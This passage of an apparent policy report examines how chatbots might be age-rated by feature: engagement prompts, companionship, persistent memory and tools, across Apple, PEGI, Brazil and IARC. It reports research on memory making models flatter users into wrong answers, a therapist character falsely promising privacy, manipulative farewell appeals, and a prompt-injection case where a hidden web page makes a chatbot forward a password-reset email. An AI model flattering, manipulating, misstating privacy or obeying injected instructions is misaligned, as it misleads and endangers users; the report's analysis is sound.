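Among engagement prompts, farewell appeals have the strongest causal evidence. They prolong conversations among adults, even after five minutes with a chatbot they have no attachment to, so the feature itself explains most of the effect. Evidence of lasting harm is missing, but a rater can still object to a product that works against a child's stated wish to leave without proof that the child becomes lonelier, especially when users lose so little if the appeal is removed. The farewell experiments justify recording and studying closing questions, unprompted messages and streaks, but not giving them as much weight as farewell appeals.

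A friendlier model makes adults somewhat more attached to it and much more likely to see it as a friend, and the British trials are good evidence that the model's manner causes this. They provide no evidence that it harms the average adult's wellbeing within a month. Personal topics affect reliance more than a friendly manner does, and people's own circumstances probably explain much of the loneliness among heavy users. Long hours of use may add to that loneliness, but nobody yet knows by how much, because users in these studies largely chose how long to talk.

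A higher age rating for companionship framing alone would therefore rest mainly on precaution about children, as PEGI's rating for loot boxes did. The case is weaker than it was for loot boxes in that a companion may comfort a lonely child, but stronger in that the children who most liked the warm chatbot had more anxiety and worse relationships at home.

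## Weighing persistent memory and tool access

Companionship framing and engagement prompts both work through a chatbot's replies. Persistent memory changes what the model reads before it replies, and tool access lets its output take effect outside the conversation. Both features are useful to children as well as adults, so a rater has to weigh their benefits as well as their risks.

### How a chatbot remembers

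A language model keeps nothing between one reply and the next, so each time the user sends a message, the app gives the model the conversation so far and the model rereads it. This is the simplest kind of memory, and it lasts only until the conversation ends. If the conversation gets too long, the app has to drop or shorten the older parts.

A model can use information from an earlier conversation only if the software stores it and gives it to the model again. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: the memory system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves notes when the user returns, and inserts them into the text the model reads. If a girl struggles with her homework, for example, the system might store the note "finds long division hard".

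Products differ in what they store and how much of it they put back:

- **Saved facts** are short statements, such as that the user is vegetarian. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to add the same list to every new conversation, whatever the topic.
- **Retrieval from past chats** searches old conversations for passages related to the new message and adds only those.
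- **Background profiles** combine many conversations into a description of the user. A profile can include guesses, for example that she is lonely, which she never stated and may never see.

### Settings a rater can tell apart

Memory can be off, available if the user opts in, or on by default. Users may also be able to edit or delete what the product has stored, so memory can be both on by default and fully editable.

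| Setting | How a rater can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Mention a fact, then ask about it in a new conversation | Facts that the company stores but the chatbot doesn't use |
| Opt-in | Repeat the test on a new account before and after switching memory on | Later prompts that press the user to switch it on |
| On by default | Run the test on a new account without changing any settings | Memory that starts only after weeks of use |
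| Editable | Correct a saved fact and ask again | A background profile that the app doesn't display |
| Deletable | Delete the fact and ask again | Copies on the company's servers |

The rater should test deletion a second time a few days later, because the software may extract the same fact again if deleting a note leaves the original conversation in place. On a child's account, the rater should also record whether the child can change the setting or only a parent can.

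### Memory makes many models more agreeable

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers had five models give personal advice, with and without a memory profile based on each student's chats, and had another model judge how agreeable the advice was. With the profile, agreeableness rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

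Some of this increase in agreeableness may have little to do with remembering the user. Gemini also became 9% more agreeable, and Llama 15%, when given invented conversations unrelated to the student. But the profile affected Gemini much more than these conversations did.

Bensal and colleagues found a likely reason. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then asked models a related question by itself, with the full earlier conversation, and with only the notes that each of three commercial memory systems had extracted from that conversation. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly when given only the question switched to the user's wrong answer.

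GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when given the full conversation, and on between 18.1% and 41.2% when given extracted notes, depending on the memory system. The effect on science and medical questions was much smaller, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The notes did more damage than the full conversation because they often kept the user's belief and lost the correction. A system might store that a user thinks antibiotics cure colds but discard the assistant's explanation of why they don't. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the switching rate for the memory system Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9% on moral questions. When the user had been right, accurate notes helped models that had first got a moral question wrong change to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of cases.

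These conversations were simulated, and human judges found many of the science ones only partly realistic. Still, the same model was more than twice as likely to give way with one memory system as with another, a difference that a yes-or-no entry for memory would hide. To test for this, a rater could tell the chatbot something false, let it object, and raise the subject again in a new conversation. Developers can also reduce the problem. Bensal and colleagues lowered the switching rate by including the assistant's side of the conversation or by storing a summary of the whole exchange.

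*PersistBench* reports much higher failure rates across 18 models, with medians of 97% on 200 cases designed to test agreement with the user's stored beliefs and 53% on 200 cases designed to test whether irrelevant personal information leaked into an answer. However, the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also made other models fail. Such failures are therefore easy to provoke, but ordinary users would presumably encounter them far less often.

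The benchmark also had 100 cases in which the model was supposed to use its memory. Success on these was only weakly related to failure on the others, so developers probably don't have to accept flattery to get useful recall.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an explicit user profile biased answers more than the other kinds of stored context it tested. Of the questions affected, 57.8% drew agreeable answers for at least three-quarters of the user profiles, and only 5.5% did so for a quarter or fewer. Having a profile therefore seems to make models more agreeable largely regardless of who the user is.

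People who use a chatbot with memory don't seem to notice much difference. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared chatbots with and without memory over repeated sessions. Participants whose chatbot remembered them were no more likely than the control group to regret their decisions or the information they had shared, and they found its replies no more appropriate or competent. The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues also found that access to earlier chats changed few outcomes. These results are reassuring about how adults experience memory, but they can't rule out the flattering advice that the other studies found, since people may be satisfied with such advice.

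### Memory as a shared past

Memory may have a stronger effect when a product combines it with other features. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. The paper proposes that three features together make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship: immediate responses to what the user has just said, retained context that gives them a shared past, and a stable persona that makes the chatbot seem like a particular individual.

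Memory and a distinct personality are separate features, so a maths tutor can remember a pupil without seeming like anyone in particular, and a vivid pirate character can forget the user overnight. If the researchers are right, memory should count for more when rating a companion than when rating a tutor. Their interpretation of what people wrote is plausible, but they did not test it by removing one feature at a time.

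The posts also describe distress when the shared past disappears or the character changes. One user reported a panic attack when the site was unavailable, and another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality. Others kept reminding a forgetful character of their history, or copied old conversations into a new account to preserve that history. Some of these people had lost access to the site or a character's familiar way of speaking, so memory was only part of the problem.

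The posts can't show how common such distress is. The researchers inferred the writers' ages from the text and instructed the model selecting quotations to prioritize dependence and distress. But even a few cases matter to a rater considering a rule against memory. A teenager who has never had the feature loses little if it stays off, while one who has relied on it for a year may need warning and a copy of her conversations before a company removes it.

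### What memory does for users

Memory can also save a child from starting again. A tutor can pick up where the last lesson ended, and a pupil writing a long story can return to the same plot the next day. A dyslexic user can ask for short sentences once, and a user who finds typing painful can mention it once, without repeating it in every conversation. None of the experiments above measured learning or accessibility, so the size of these benefits is unclear.

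Most of these uses need only a few stored facts that the user could see and correct. They don't require a chatbot to remember, for example, that a child was crying about her parents on Tuesday.

### Who keeps the conversations

A chatbot can stop using old conversations while the company continues to store them. California's lawmakers initially tried to deal with both. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the bill that became Adam's Law, as amended on 25 June 2026. That version would have put children's accounts in an "ephemeral mode" by default. Companies would have had to permanently delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to persistent memory.

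The final law omits the deletion rule but still requires memory to be off by default for children. The final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) appears to make an exception for users aged 16 and 17 if the company has effective safeguards, such as preventing the chatbot from returning to earlier conversations on risky topics.

The law bars companies from selling personal information gathered from a child through the chatbot, and lets them use it only for limited purposes, such as providing the service or protecting users. After certain self-harm incidents, a company must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. Deleting everything after 48 hours could have destroyed evidence that a family needed to find out what a chatbot had told their child.

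Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why storage matters even if a chatbot never mentions an old conversation again. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the $10 million opening bid came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm that had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. The judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bid, and the company named the investment firm Octave Advisors.

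Character.AI's planned auction was to include private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. It also covered location-related data and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and 42 attorneys general objected. North Carolina's attorney general said the court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

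The terms had changed by the time the auction ended. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company said Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Character.AI denied selling user data to a data buyer. It said chat histories would move with the platform so existing users could continue their conversations, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 would be transferred. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

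Leaving out minors' accounts is a substantial improvement, but it depends on the ages in the company's records. A 14-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old could still have her conversations transferred. A 19-year-old who confided in a character at 15 probably could too. The attorneys general had specifically objected to the sale of chats that users created as minors.

Users may also have misunderstood who could see their conversations. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a therapist character promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Character.AI's privacy policy, as recorded by ConductAtlas, allowed it to disclose certain information in a sale of its assets. A rater can easily ask a chatbot who else can read the conversation and compare the answer with the privacy policy.

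When a company fails, the conversations it has stored can be sold. In August 2026, Google agreed to pay $10 million for internal data from the defunct Spirit Airlines, including its archive of staff Microsoft Teams chats (Law, 2026, *Google Pays $10m for 500 Million Teams Chats*). A rating for memory should therefore cover how long a company keeps conversations as well as whether the chatbot recalls them.

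### How a chatbot uses a tool

A language model can only produce output such as text, so it needs other software to send an email or buy a ticket. The developer gives the model a list of tools, describing each tool and the information needed to use it. If a user asks the chatbot to email her teacher, the model writes a structured request that names the email tool and fills in the address, subject and message. The app reads the request and sends the email. It then adds the result to the conversation, and the model either replies to the user or requests another tool.

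The app can check a request before carrying it out. It might ask the user to confirm a message, refuse to send it to an address outside the school, or limit purchases to £10. A rater can test these controls without knowing how the model works, and they still apply if the model makes a mistake.

An agent repeats this cycle many times to complete a longer task. Asked to organise a birthday party, it might search for venues, read their websites, compare prices, email the guests and pay a deposit. An early mistake, such as the wrong date, can affect every later step.

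### Grading tools by their consequences

Tools differ in how much damage they can do and in whether anyone can undo it.

| Tool | What can go wrong | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a web page | The chatbot relies on false information or follows instructions hidden in the page | Usually, if it has taken no other action |
| Send a message | It reveals a secret, insults someone or contacts a stranger | Rarely, once someone has read it |
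| Spend money | It buys the wrong thing or pays a fraudster | Sometimes, through a refund |
| Run code | It deletes files, changes settings or attacks another system | Easily in an isolated test environment, perhaps never on a real computer |

The same tool can rate at either end of the scale depending on how it is set up. Running code is harmless when it draws a graph in an isolated environment, but with access to a family's computer it might delete every photo on it. A rater therefore needs to record what the tool can reach, whether the app asks for confirmation, and any limits on spending or recipients.

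Combinations of tools can be more dangerous than any single tool, and a rater who graded each tool separately would miss this danger. Suppose a chatbot can read a user's email, open web pages and send messages. A fraudster could hide instructions on a page telling the chatbot to find a password reset email and forward it. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

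### Schemes based on autonomy

Several research groups have published levels for AI agents. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by capability and, separately, by autonomy, which ranges from a tool that the user fully controls to an agent that works on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines each level by what remains for the user to do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on how much of a program's operation the model controls.

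| Scheme | What the levels describe | Levels, from least to most autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The role of the AI | No AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, agent |
| Feng and colleagues | The role of the user | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | Simple processor, router, tool call, multi-step agent, fully autonomous agent |

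The schemes use some of the same words for different things. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that advises when a person asks, while Feng and colleagues use it for a user whose agent leads the work. Printing either set of names on a product would confuse most parents.

Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels are the easiest to turn into a test. A rater can give an agent a task and record whether it asks before each action, asks only before risky ones, or just lets the user watch. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can give a very capable model little freedom.

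None of these autonomy scales measures consequences directly. An agent that sorts holiday photos without supervision is more autonomous than one that asks before each bank transfer, but a mistake by the second could do far more harm. Mitchell and colleagues reserve their highest level for models that create and run new code. Taken literally, this rule might rank a homework assistant that plots graphs in an isolated environment above an assistant that emails strangers.

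The schemes also assume that the user can supervise properly. A nine-year-old asked to approve a payment to an unfamiliar website may press "yes" to make the message go away. Tired adults do this too, but a child is less likely to know what a suspicious payment looks like. For a child's account, a confirmation request should count as a strong safeguard only if it goes to a parent.

### Why tools need their own label

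The main risks of tool access are error, fraud and harm to other people. An agent can send a user's medical records to the wrong person even if she feels no attachment to it, and it can send an abusive email to someone who has never used the product. Most of these risks also apply to adults. A 45-year-old may have more money to lose than a teenager, and he couldn't learn from an 18 rating whether an agent could spend it.

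A single age rating would combine these risks with those of memory and companionship framing. A companion with no tools and a coding agent with no persona might both be rated 16, for different reasons. Parents could not tell from the number whether to talk to their child about a virtual boyfriend or remove a saved bank card. Developers would also have less reason to add a spending limit if the companion features already determined the rating.

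The alternative is to publish two scales. An age rating would cover how the product, including its memory, may affect a young user. A tool label would apply to users of every age and state the most serious action the chatbot can take and whether it asks first. Labels such as "Can send messages, asks first" and "Can spend up to £50 without asking" would be more informative than an autonomy level of three or four.

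The best argument for a single rating is that parents may ignore a second label. Parents have ignored game rating boards' notices about purchases, which is partly why PEGI moved features into the age rating. A parent choosing an app in a hurry would also find two scales harder to use.

A few tools should therefore count towards the age rating as well. Contact with strangers, unsupervised payments and open access to the web present particular risks to children, and Apple's app store already considers unrestricted web access in its age ratings. An age rating would usually add little for a tool that runs code, since the danger depends mostly on what the code can access.

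Memory and tools also affect each other, so the same rater should examine both. An email tool can give a chatbot secrets that the user never typed, and a malicious web page might plant a false note in its memory that influences conversations weeks later. *PersistBench* did not test agents that use tools, so its failure rates don't measure how often a bad memory leads to a bad action. As a simple first test, a rater could give the agent an old address, correct it, and then ask it in a new conversation to send a parcel, checking which address it uses.

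## How chatbots are already rated

A chatbot needs an age rating to be listed in Apple's or Google's app store. Apple bases the rating on its own questionnaire, while Google Play uses the IARC form. Brazil has added criteria for AI to its national rating system. None of these schemes fully covers memory, engagement prompts, companionship framing and tool access.

### Apple's early concern with possible text

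Apple at first focused on the text a model might produce. In 2023, Blix submitted an update to its email app BlueMail that used ChatGPT to draft emails from a user's earlier messages and calendar. According to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older*, Apple's reviewers worried that the tool could produce text unsuitable for children and asked Blix either to raise the app's rating from 4+ to 17+ or to add content filtering. Blix answered that the app already filtered content and that a much higher rating could put off new users. It also complained that other apps advertising similar functions had no such restriction.

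At the time, 17+ was Apple's highest rating, and gambling apps received it too. BlueMail would have received the same rating because of text that nobody had shown it produced. Someone rating the app by its features would probably have been more interested in the update's access to private emails, which was not Apple's stated concern.

### Capabilities in the 2025 questionnaire

In July 2025, Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, keeping 4+ and 9+ for younger children. Developers had to complete a longer questionnaire by 31 January 2026 to keep submitting updates, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

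The new form covers "capabilities" as well as content. In Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*, unrestricted web access sets a minimum rating of 16+, and social media, which Apple added to the form in 2026, sets a minimum of 13+. These are floor rules like PEGI's. An app can have user-generated content, messaging, location sharing and advertising and still be rated 4+.

The capabilities do not fit chatbots well. Apple defines messaging and chat as users communicating with one another, so a conversation with a machine does not count. Unrestricted web access means the user can visit any page, for example through a built-in browser. A chatbot that summarises web pages for a child doesn't clearly meet that definition, even though it may give the child much the same information.

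Many of the content questions depend on frequency, which is hard to establish for a chatbot. An app is rated 13+ if it contains infrequent medical information and 16+ if the information is frequent. A publisher can count the medical articles in a health magazine, but how much medical information a chatbot gives depends on what its user asks. The same problem arises with war, real crimes and ethical dilemmas, where infrequent references make an app 9+ and frequent ones make it 16+. For example, a pupil revising for a history exam could prompt frequent references to war in an afternoon.

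Apple could treat chatbot features as it treats social feeds if it asked developers about them. Since September 2026, developers submitting an app or update have had to declare whether it lets users spread or react to other people's posts through a feed. PPC Land explains that declaring such a feature sets the 13+ minimum, adds a label to the app's store page, and brings the app under a daily time limit that parents can set for social media. The app's official category makes no difference, so a recipe app with a public comment feed could be included.

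A developer can avoid the 13+ minimum by disabling the feed for children under 13 and using Apple's system to check users' age ranges. This is a mitigation credit, a lower rating granted because a protective setting is on by default.

The new time limits cover social media, games and entertainment. Apple identifies games and entertainment apps based on the category the developer chose, so a companion app with no social feed that is listed under another category would seem to fall outside all three limits, even though long hours of use are one of the main concerns about companions.

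### Romantic companions at 18+

Apple's first age rule specifically for virtual companions applies to romantic ones. Levytam (November 2026) reported in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions* that all developers must complete new declarations on dating, romantic companions and location sharing by 12 January 2027.

Apple's 18+ rating applies to a virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic content. Its example is a "persistent character, avatar, or conversational companion" that has such exchanges with the user, "whether scripted or generated". A romance game with dialogue written entirely by people could therefore get the same rating as an AI girlfriend.

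The rule covers both a feature and content. A rater can see from the app whether it offers a persistent character, but has to talk to the character to find out whether it flirts. Apple lists the rule under mature themes, alongside swearing and horror, rather than under capabilities.

It is unclear whether the rule covers an assistant that plays a boyfriend only on request. If one such conversation is enough, many general assistants might need an 18+ rating. If only default behaviour counts, a companion's developer could remove romance from the opening script and wait for users to request it. The word "persistent" may mean that the role must last beyond a single conversation.

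Apple's table has no entry for memory, engagement prompts or companionship without sex or romance. Nothing in it would raise an app above 4+ if a cartoon fox remembered a six-year-old's secrets, sent her five notifications a day and begged her not to leave, as long as the fox never flirted, swore or brought up another listed subject. The developer could choose a higher rating, and Apple's reviewers could object as they did with BlueMail, but they would not learn of the problem from the questionnaire alone.

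The research on companions does little to justify this omission, since neither the farewell appeals nor the reported disruption to daily life depended on romance.

### Different ages for the same mechanic

Apple adjusts its ratings to local rules in four countries. Apple lists the following minimum ages:

| Feature | Default | Australia | Brazil | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
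| Loot boxes | 9+ | 16+ | 18 | All ages | 12+ |
| Location sharing | 4+ | 4+ | 16 | All ages | All ages |
| Social media | 13+ | 13+ | 16 | 15+ | 16+ |
| Unrestricted web access | 16+ | 16+ | 16 | 15+ | 16+ |
| Dating apps and romantic companions | 18+ | 18+ | 18 | 19+ | 18+ |

The same game with loot boxes can be open to children of all ages in South Korea and restricted to adults in Brazil. The App Store has no separate rating for Europe, so a new football game with random card packs could be 9+ on an iPhone and PEGI 16 on a console. Regulators have drawn very different conclusions from the same research on loot boxes. There is less research on chatbot memory, so a body that sets a minimum age for it should expect at least as much disagreement.

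The ages for romantic companions look much more consistent because Apple puts them in the same category as dating apps, so they automatically get whatever age applies to dating. This doesn't mean that five sets of regulators have considered romantic companions and agreed. Brazil's own criterion for romantic relationships, for example, covers only connections between users.

### Brazil's criteria for AI

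Brazil has gone further than Apple in setting age ratings for AI itself. Ordinance 1,048 of 2025 has applied to apps since 17 March 2026. It bases an app's rating on its content, functions and business model and on the behaviour it facilitates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. Ricardo Lewandowski, the justice minister who signed it, said the old system had considered only sex, nudity, drugs and violence. Officials would now also consider contact with unknown adults, unauthorised purchases and potentially dangerous interactions with AI agents, Itabira Online reported.

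The detailed criteria are in the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's *Guia Prático de Audiovisual, Aplicativos e RPG* (2025), the justice ministry's rating guide. Several of them apply to chatbots:

| Minimum age | What the product does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Gives pre-programmed, supervised answers for teaching | A program that sets a sum, marks the answer and moves on |
| 10 | Holds an educational dialogue and adapts to the child | A reading app that chooses easier or harder stories |
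| 14 | Generates text, images, audio or video from open prompts | A text adventure that invents the story as the player acts |
| 16 | Uses design to encourage prolonged or repeated use | An app with insistent notifications |
| 18 | Can generate sexual, violent or other sensitive material | A tool that makes pornographic deepfakes |

A product can get the educational rating of 10 only if it has no advertising, location sharing or purchases, which gives companies that want to reach younger children a reason to leave these out. The same underlying model could be rated suitable from age 10 in a reading tutor and from 14 in a general assistant. This fits how developers build these products, but a lonely ten-year-old can still confide in a reading tutor.

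The rating of 14 applies only if generating material is the product's main purpose. A search engine that summarises its results or a program that corrects grammar is exempt. BlueMail might well have avoided the rating under this exception, since people open an email app to deal with their email.

The remaining criteria still involve much of the difficulty of rating output. The 14 rating can rise if the AI is capable of generating content that belongs in a higher age group. The ministry will have to decide whether "capable" refers to what a chatbot does by default, anything it will do on request, or anything a determined user can get it to do. The 18 rating also covers interactions that imitate doctors, psychologists or therapists, especially if they lead the user to treat the AI as a source of clinical or emotional guidance. This would apply to a therapist character on Character.AI. Read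 literally, it might also apply to any general assistant that helps a teenager talk about a bad day.

The 16 rating for engagement mechanisms is easier to apply. Most of its examples, such as infinite scrolling and automatic playback, come from video apps, but the criterion also covers insistent notifications and manipulative designs that encourage users to stay or keep returning. A companion chatbot that pleads with users every time they say goodbye would probably meet it. PEGI is more lenient about some of the same techniques and sets a minimum age of 7 for games that reward players for returning.

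Developers can also earn a mitigation credit under the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública's criteria. Time limits, fewer notifications and content blocking can reduce the rating, but they must be on by default, and the developer needs evidence that they work, such as usability tests or audits. A time limit doesn't count if a child can switch it off without an adult's consent. Brazil therefore combines starting ages with some of the case-by-case judgment used in Germany.

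Apple and Brazil leave different gaps among the four features:

| Feature | Apple's default ages | Brazil's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | No entry | No criterion of its own; 16 may apply to personalised recommendations, especially if the user can't turn them off |
| Engagement prompts | No entry | 16 for insistent notifications and pressure to stay or return |
| Companionship framing | 18+ if sexual or romantic | 18 if it imitates a therapist or doctor; nothing for a friend or partner as such |
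| Tool access | 16+ for unrestricted web browsing by the user | 14 for online purchases, 16 for location sharing; nothing for a chatbot acting alone |

An AI boyfriend with clean language could therefore be rated as low as 14 in Brazil, or 16 if it sent insistent messages, while Apple's rule would make it 18+. Brazil would rate the cartoon fox more strictly than Apple would because of its notifications.

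Apple converts developers' answers into Brazilian age ratings for its store there, but its table for Brazil has no entry for generative AI. The developer of a general chatbot could therefore answer every question honestly and still get a rating below the guide's rating of 14, unless something else in the app raised it. Brazil's system relies mainly on self-rating, and the ministry can later confirm or change the result.

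It is still unclear how the ministry will apply the criteria to a well-known chatbot. In September 2026, Franco (2026) reported in *Governo mira 13 apps de 'namorados de IA' por riscos a menores* that the government was targeting 13 "AI boyfriend" apps, including Character.AI and Replika, over age checks, sexualised content and data collection. The rating guide addresses all three concerns but has no criterion for chatbots that act as romantic partners.

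### Google Play and the IARC form

Google Play's ratings come from the IARC questionnaire, and they have sometimes differed sharply from Apple's. MacRumors reported that when Microsoft added ChatGPT's technology to its Bing app, the app was rated 17+ in Apple's store but had no such restriction on Google Play.

Brazil's new criteria also apply to apps rated through IARC. One of the guide's ten notices about interactive features is "Interação com I.A.", which warns that an AI may generate unpredictable and unfiltered replies. The form would need to include at least one question about AI for this notice to be issued.

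If the answer is yes, ratings outside Brazil might still not change. The ESRB's notices don't affect its age ratings, and PEGI's rule on communication concerns contact with other people. PEGI's rules on returning to a game come closer to applying, since companion apps can also have daily rewards and streaks, but PEGI wrote those rules for games.

The two stores also differed on Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. Apple reportedly removed it from its store while Google Play rated it Teen. A store can remove an app for reasons unrelated to age, so the removal doesn't prove that the Teen rating was too low. But a parent with an Android phone would have seen an ordinary teenage rating for an app that iPhone users could no longer download.

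### Ratings from outside the app stores

Testers at Common Sense Media, the American review group, use AI products themselves rather than relying on a developer's answers. They do some of this through accounts registered to teenagers, and the group publishes risk levels as high as "unacceptable". In April 2025, after testing Character.AI, Nomi and Replika with researchers from Stanford, it concluded that nobody under 18 should use social AI companions. It based this on harmful replies and on designs that encouraged emotional attachment, so its method combines an output rating with a feature rating.

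This approach can catch the cartoon fox that Apple's form would miss. But a single risk level doesn't include the reason for it, so a parent who sees "unacceptable" has to read the full review to learn whether the testers were more worried about sexual replies or emotional dependence. The group also can't test every app or make a store display its verdict.

In a 2025 study, parents and experts asked for film-style ratings of individual AI characters. On a platform such as Character.AI, these could distinguish a chemistry tutor from a jealous boyfriend, which a single app rating can't do. But memory, notifications and payments are usually features of the platform, so parents would need a rating for the app too.

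Character ratings would also be difficult to produce, because Character.AI's users can make new characters faster than a committee could review them. The platform would have to use software to label the characters or ask creators to label their own, and a creator who wanted a large teenage audience would have an incentive to label a jealous boyfriend character as a friend.

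## Turning features into an age: rules and a worked example

After listing a chatbot's features, a rater has to turn the list into an age rating. The choice of rule can matter as much as the list. For example, PEGI's and Apple's existing rules would rank a companion chatbot and a general assistant in opposite orders.

### Three products and four rules

The three products below are invented:

- **The tutor** answers questions about schoolwork. It has no persona, forgets each conversation and sells nothing.
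- **The companion** acts as a friend, never as a romantic partner. It remembers the user, sends her a message every day, and shows a friendship level that falls if she stays away. It also sells outfits for its character, with a timer counting down to the end of the offer.
- **The assistant** has no persona and no paid plan. It remembers users by default, has a browser that opens any page, and can pay in online shops with a saved card.

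Assume for now that all three give replies suitable for a small child, so that any difference in age comes from the features. A board could convert those features into a result in four ways:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Floor rule | Age = the highest of C, F₁, F₂, F₃ … |
| Points total | Age = the higher of C and the age band for W₁ + W₂ + W₃ … |
| Combination rule | Age = the highest of C, every F, and every P |
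| Plain labels | Age = C, with the features listed beside it |

C is the age rating the content alone would get. Each F is the minimum age for one of the product's features, and each W is the number of points for one feature. Each P is the minimum age for a listed combination of features that the product has.

### The highest minimum wins

PEGI wrote its minimum-age rules for games, so a rater can apply them to chatbots only by analogy. The tutor has none of the features on PEGI's list and gets a 3, the lowest age. The companion's daily messages resemble incentives to return, which have a minimum of 7. Its falling friendship level is a loss of status, which has a minimum of 12, and so does its countdown offer. The companion therefore gets a 12, the highest of these minimums. The assistant gets a 3, because PEGI has no minimum for memory, browsing or ordinary payments.

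Under Apple's table, the assistant gets 16+ for unrestricted web access, while the tutor and the companion both get 4+. Apple has no entry for anything the companion does. Apple's *Age Ratings* suggests this is because it asks developers to declare only sensitive content and features "that might introduce such content". A browser can lead a child to pornography, but a falling friendship level only pressures her to come back.

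A floor rule gives the developer a strong reason to remove whichever feature sets the age and no reason to change the others. If the companion's developer dropped the countdown offer, PEGI's rating would stay at 12 because of the friendship level. Dropping both would lower it to 7. The developer could also add any number of new features with minimums of 12 or below without raising the age, so a floor rule doesn't account for the combined effect of many features.

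Developers can game a floor rule by redesigning a feature until it no longer fits the definition. The companion might reset everyone's friendship level each Monday and let daily visits build it up again. Users would then lose the level whether or not they stayed away, so the developer could argue for a 7 instead of a 12, even though a child would feel much the same pressure to return.

### Adding up points

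A points total accounts for the way features add up. The nearest published precedent is probably *Risk Characteristics Checklist for Games (RCCG, German language version)* (Rehbein, Gentile and colleagues, 2024), which is designed for recording and assessing structural features of video games that may contribute to problematic play. The chatbot weights below are invented, and no study supports the exact numbers.

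| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Friend persona | 1 |
| Memory on by default | 2 |
| Daily messages | 2 |
| Countdown offer | 2 |
| Loss of status for staying away | 3 |
| Open web browser | 3 |
| Payments | 3 |
| Romance | 3 |

Suppose a product is rated 3 for up to 2 points, 7 for 3 to 5 points, 12 for 6 to 8, 16 for 9 to 11, and 18 for 12 or more. The tutor has no points and gets a 3. The companion has 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 points and gets a 16. The assistant has 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 points and gets a 12.

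If memory counts for 3 points instead of 2, the assistant rises to 9 points and a rating of 16. The companion rises to 11 points but its rating stays at 16, and the tutor's rating stays at 3. The extra point adds four years to the assistant's rating and none to the companion's, although both have the same kind of memory. A committee could defend either weight, since the effect of memory on a model's answers varies so much between memory systems.

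Developers can also use the totals to find the smallest change that would lower the age rating. With memory back at 2 points, the companion needs to lose only two points to be rated 12. Its developer could drop the countdown offer and keep the falling friendship level, which carries more points but may also do more to bring users back.

A points total can give too low an age rating to a product with one serious feature. A romantic companion with no memory, messages or shop would have 4 points, one for the persona and three for romance, and would be rated 7. No ratings board would accept that, so even a points scheme needs minimum ratings for its most serious features.

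### Combinations and labels without an age

Some features matter more in combination. A board could add a rule to PEGI's list that a product with both memory and a friend persona is rated at least 16, on the theory that a shared past and a stable character make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship. The companion would rise from 12 to 16. The assistant would keep its 3 because it has memory but no persona. A similar rule for tools could cover products that can read private data, open untrusted web pages and send information out.

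This gives developers a reason to keep risky features apart, but it misses any combination that nobody thought to list. The eight features in the points table form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and researchers have studied very few of them. A developer could also release the companion with memory off and have the character ask each new user to turn it on, so the rater should count any feature that a child can switch on herself.

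Plain labels avoid all these calculations. The three products would all get the lowest age rating, and the companion's label would list its memory, messages, friendship level and countdown offer. The ESRB uses a version of this system, and TechSpot reports that it has no plans to raise ratings for loot boxes or online features.

If a label doesn't change the age rating, developers have little reason to game it, but also little reason to improve the product. Software can't easily help parents who overlook the label, because Apple's parental controls use the age rating. A phone set to block apps rated above 12 would still allow the companion app, whatever its label listed.

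### Adding romance to the companion

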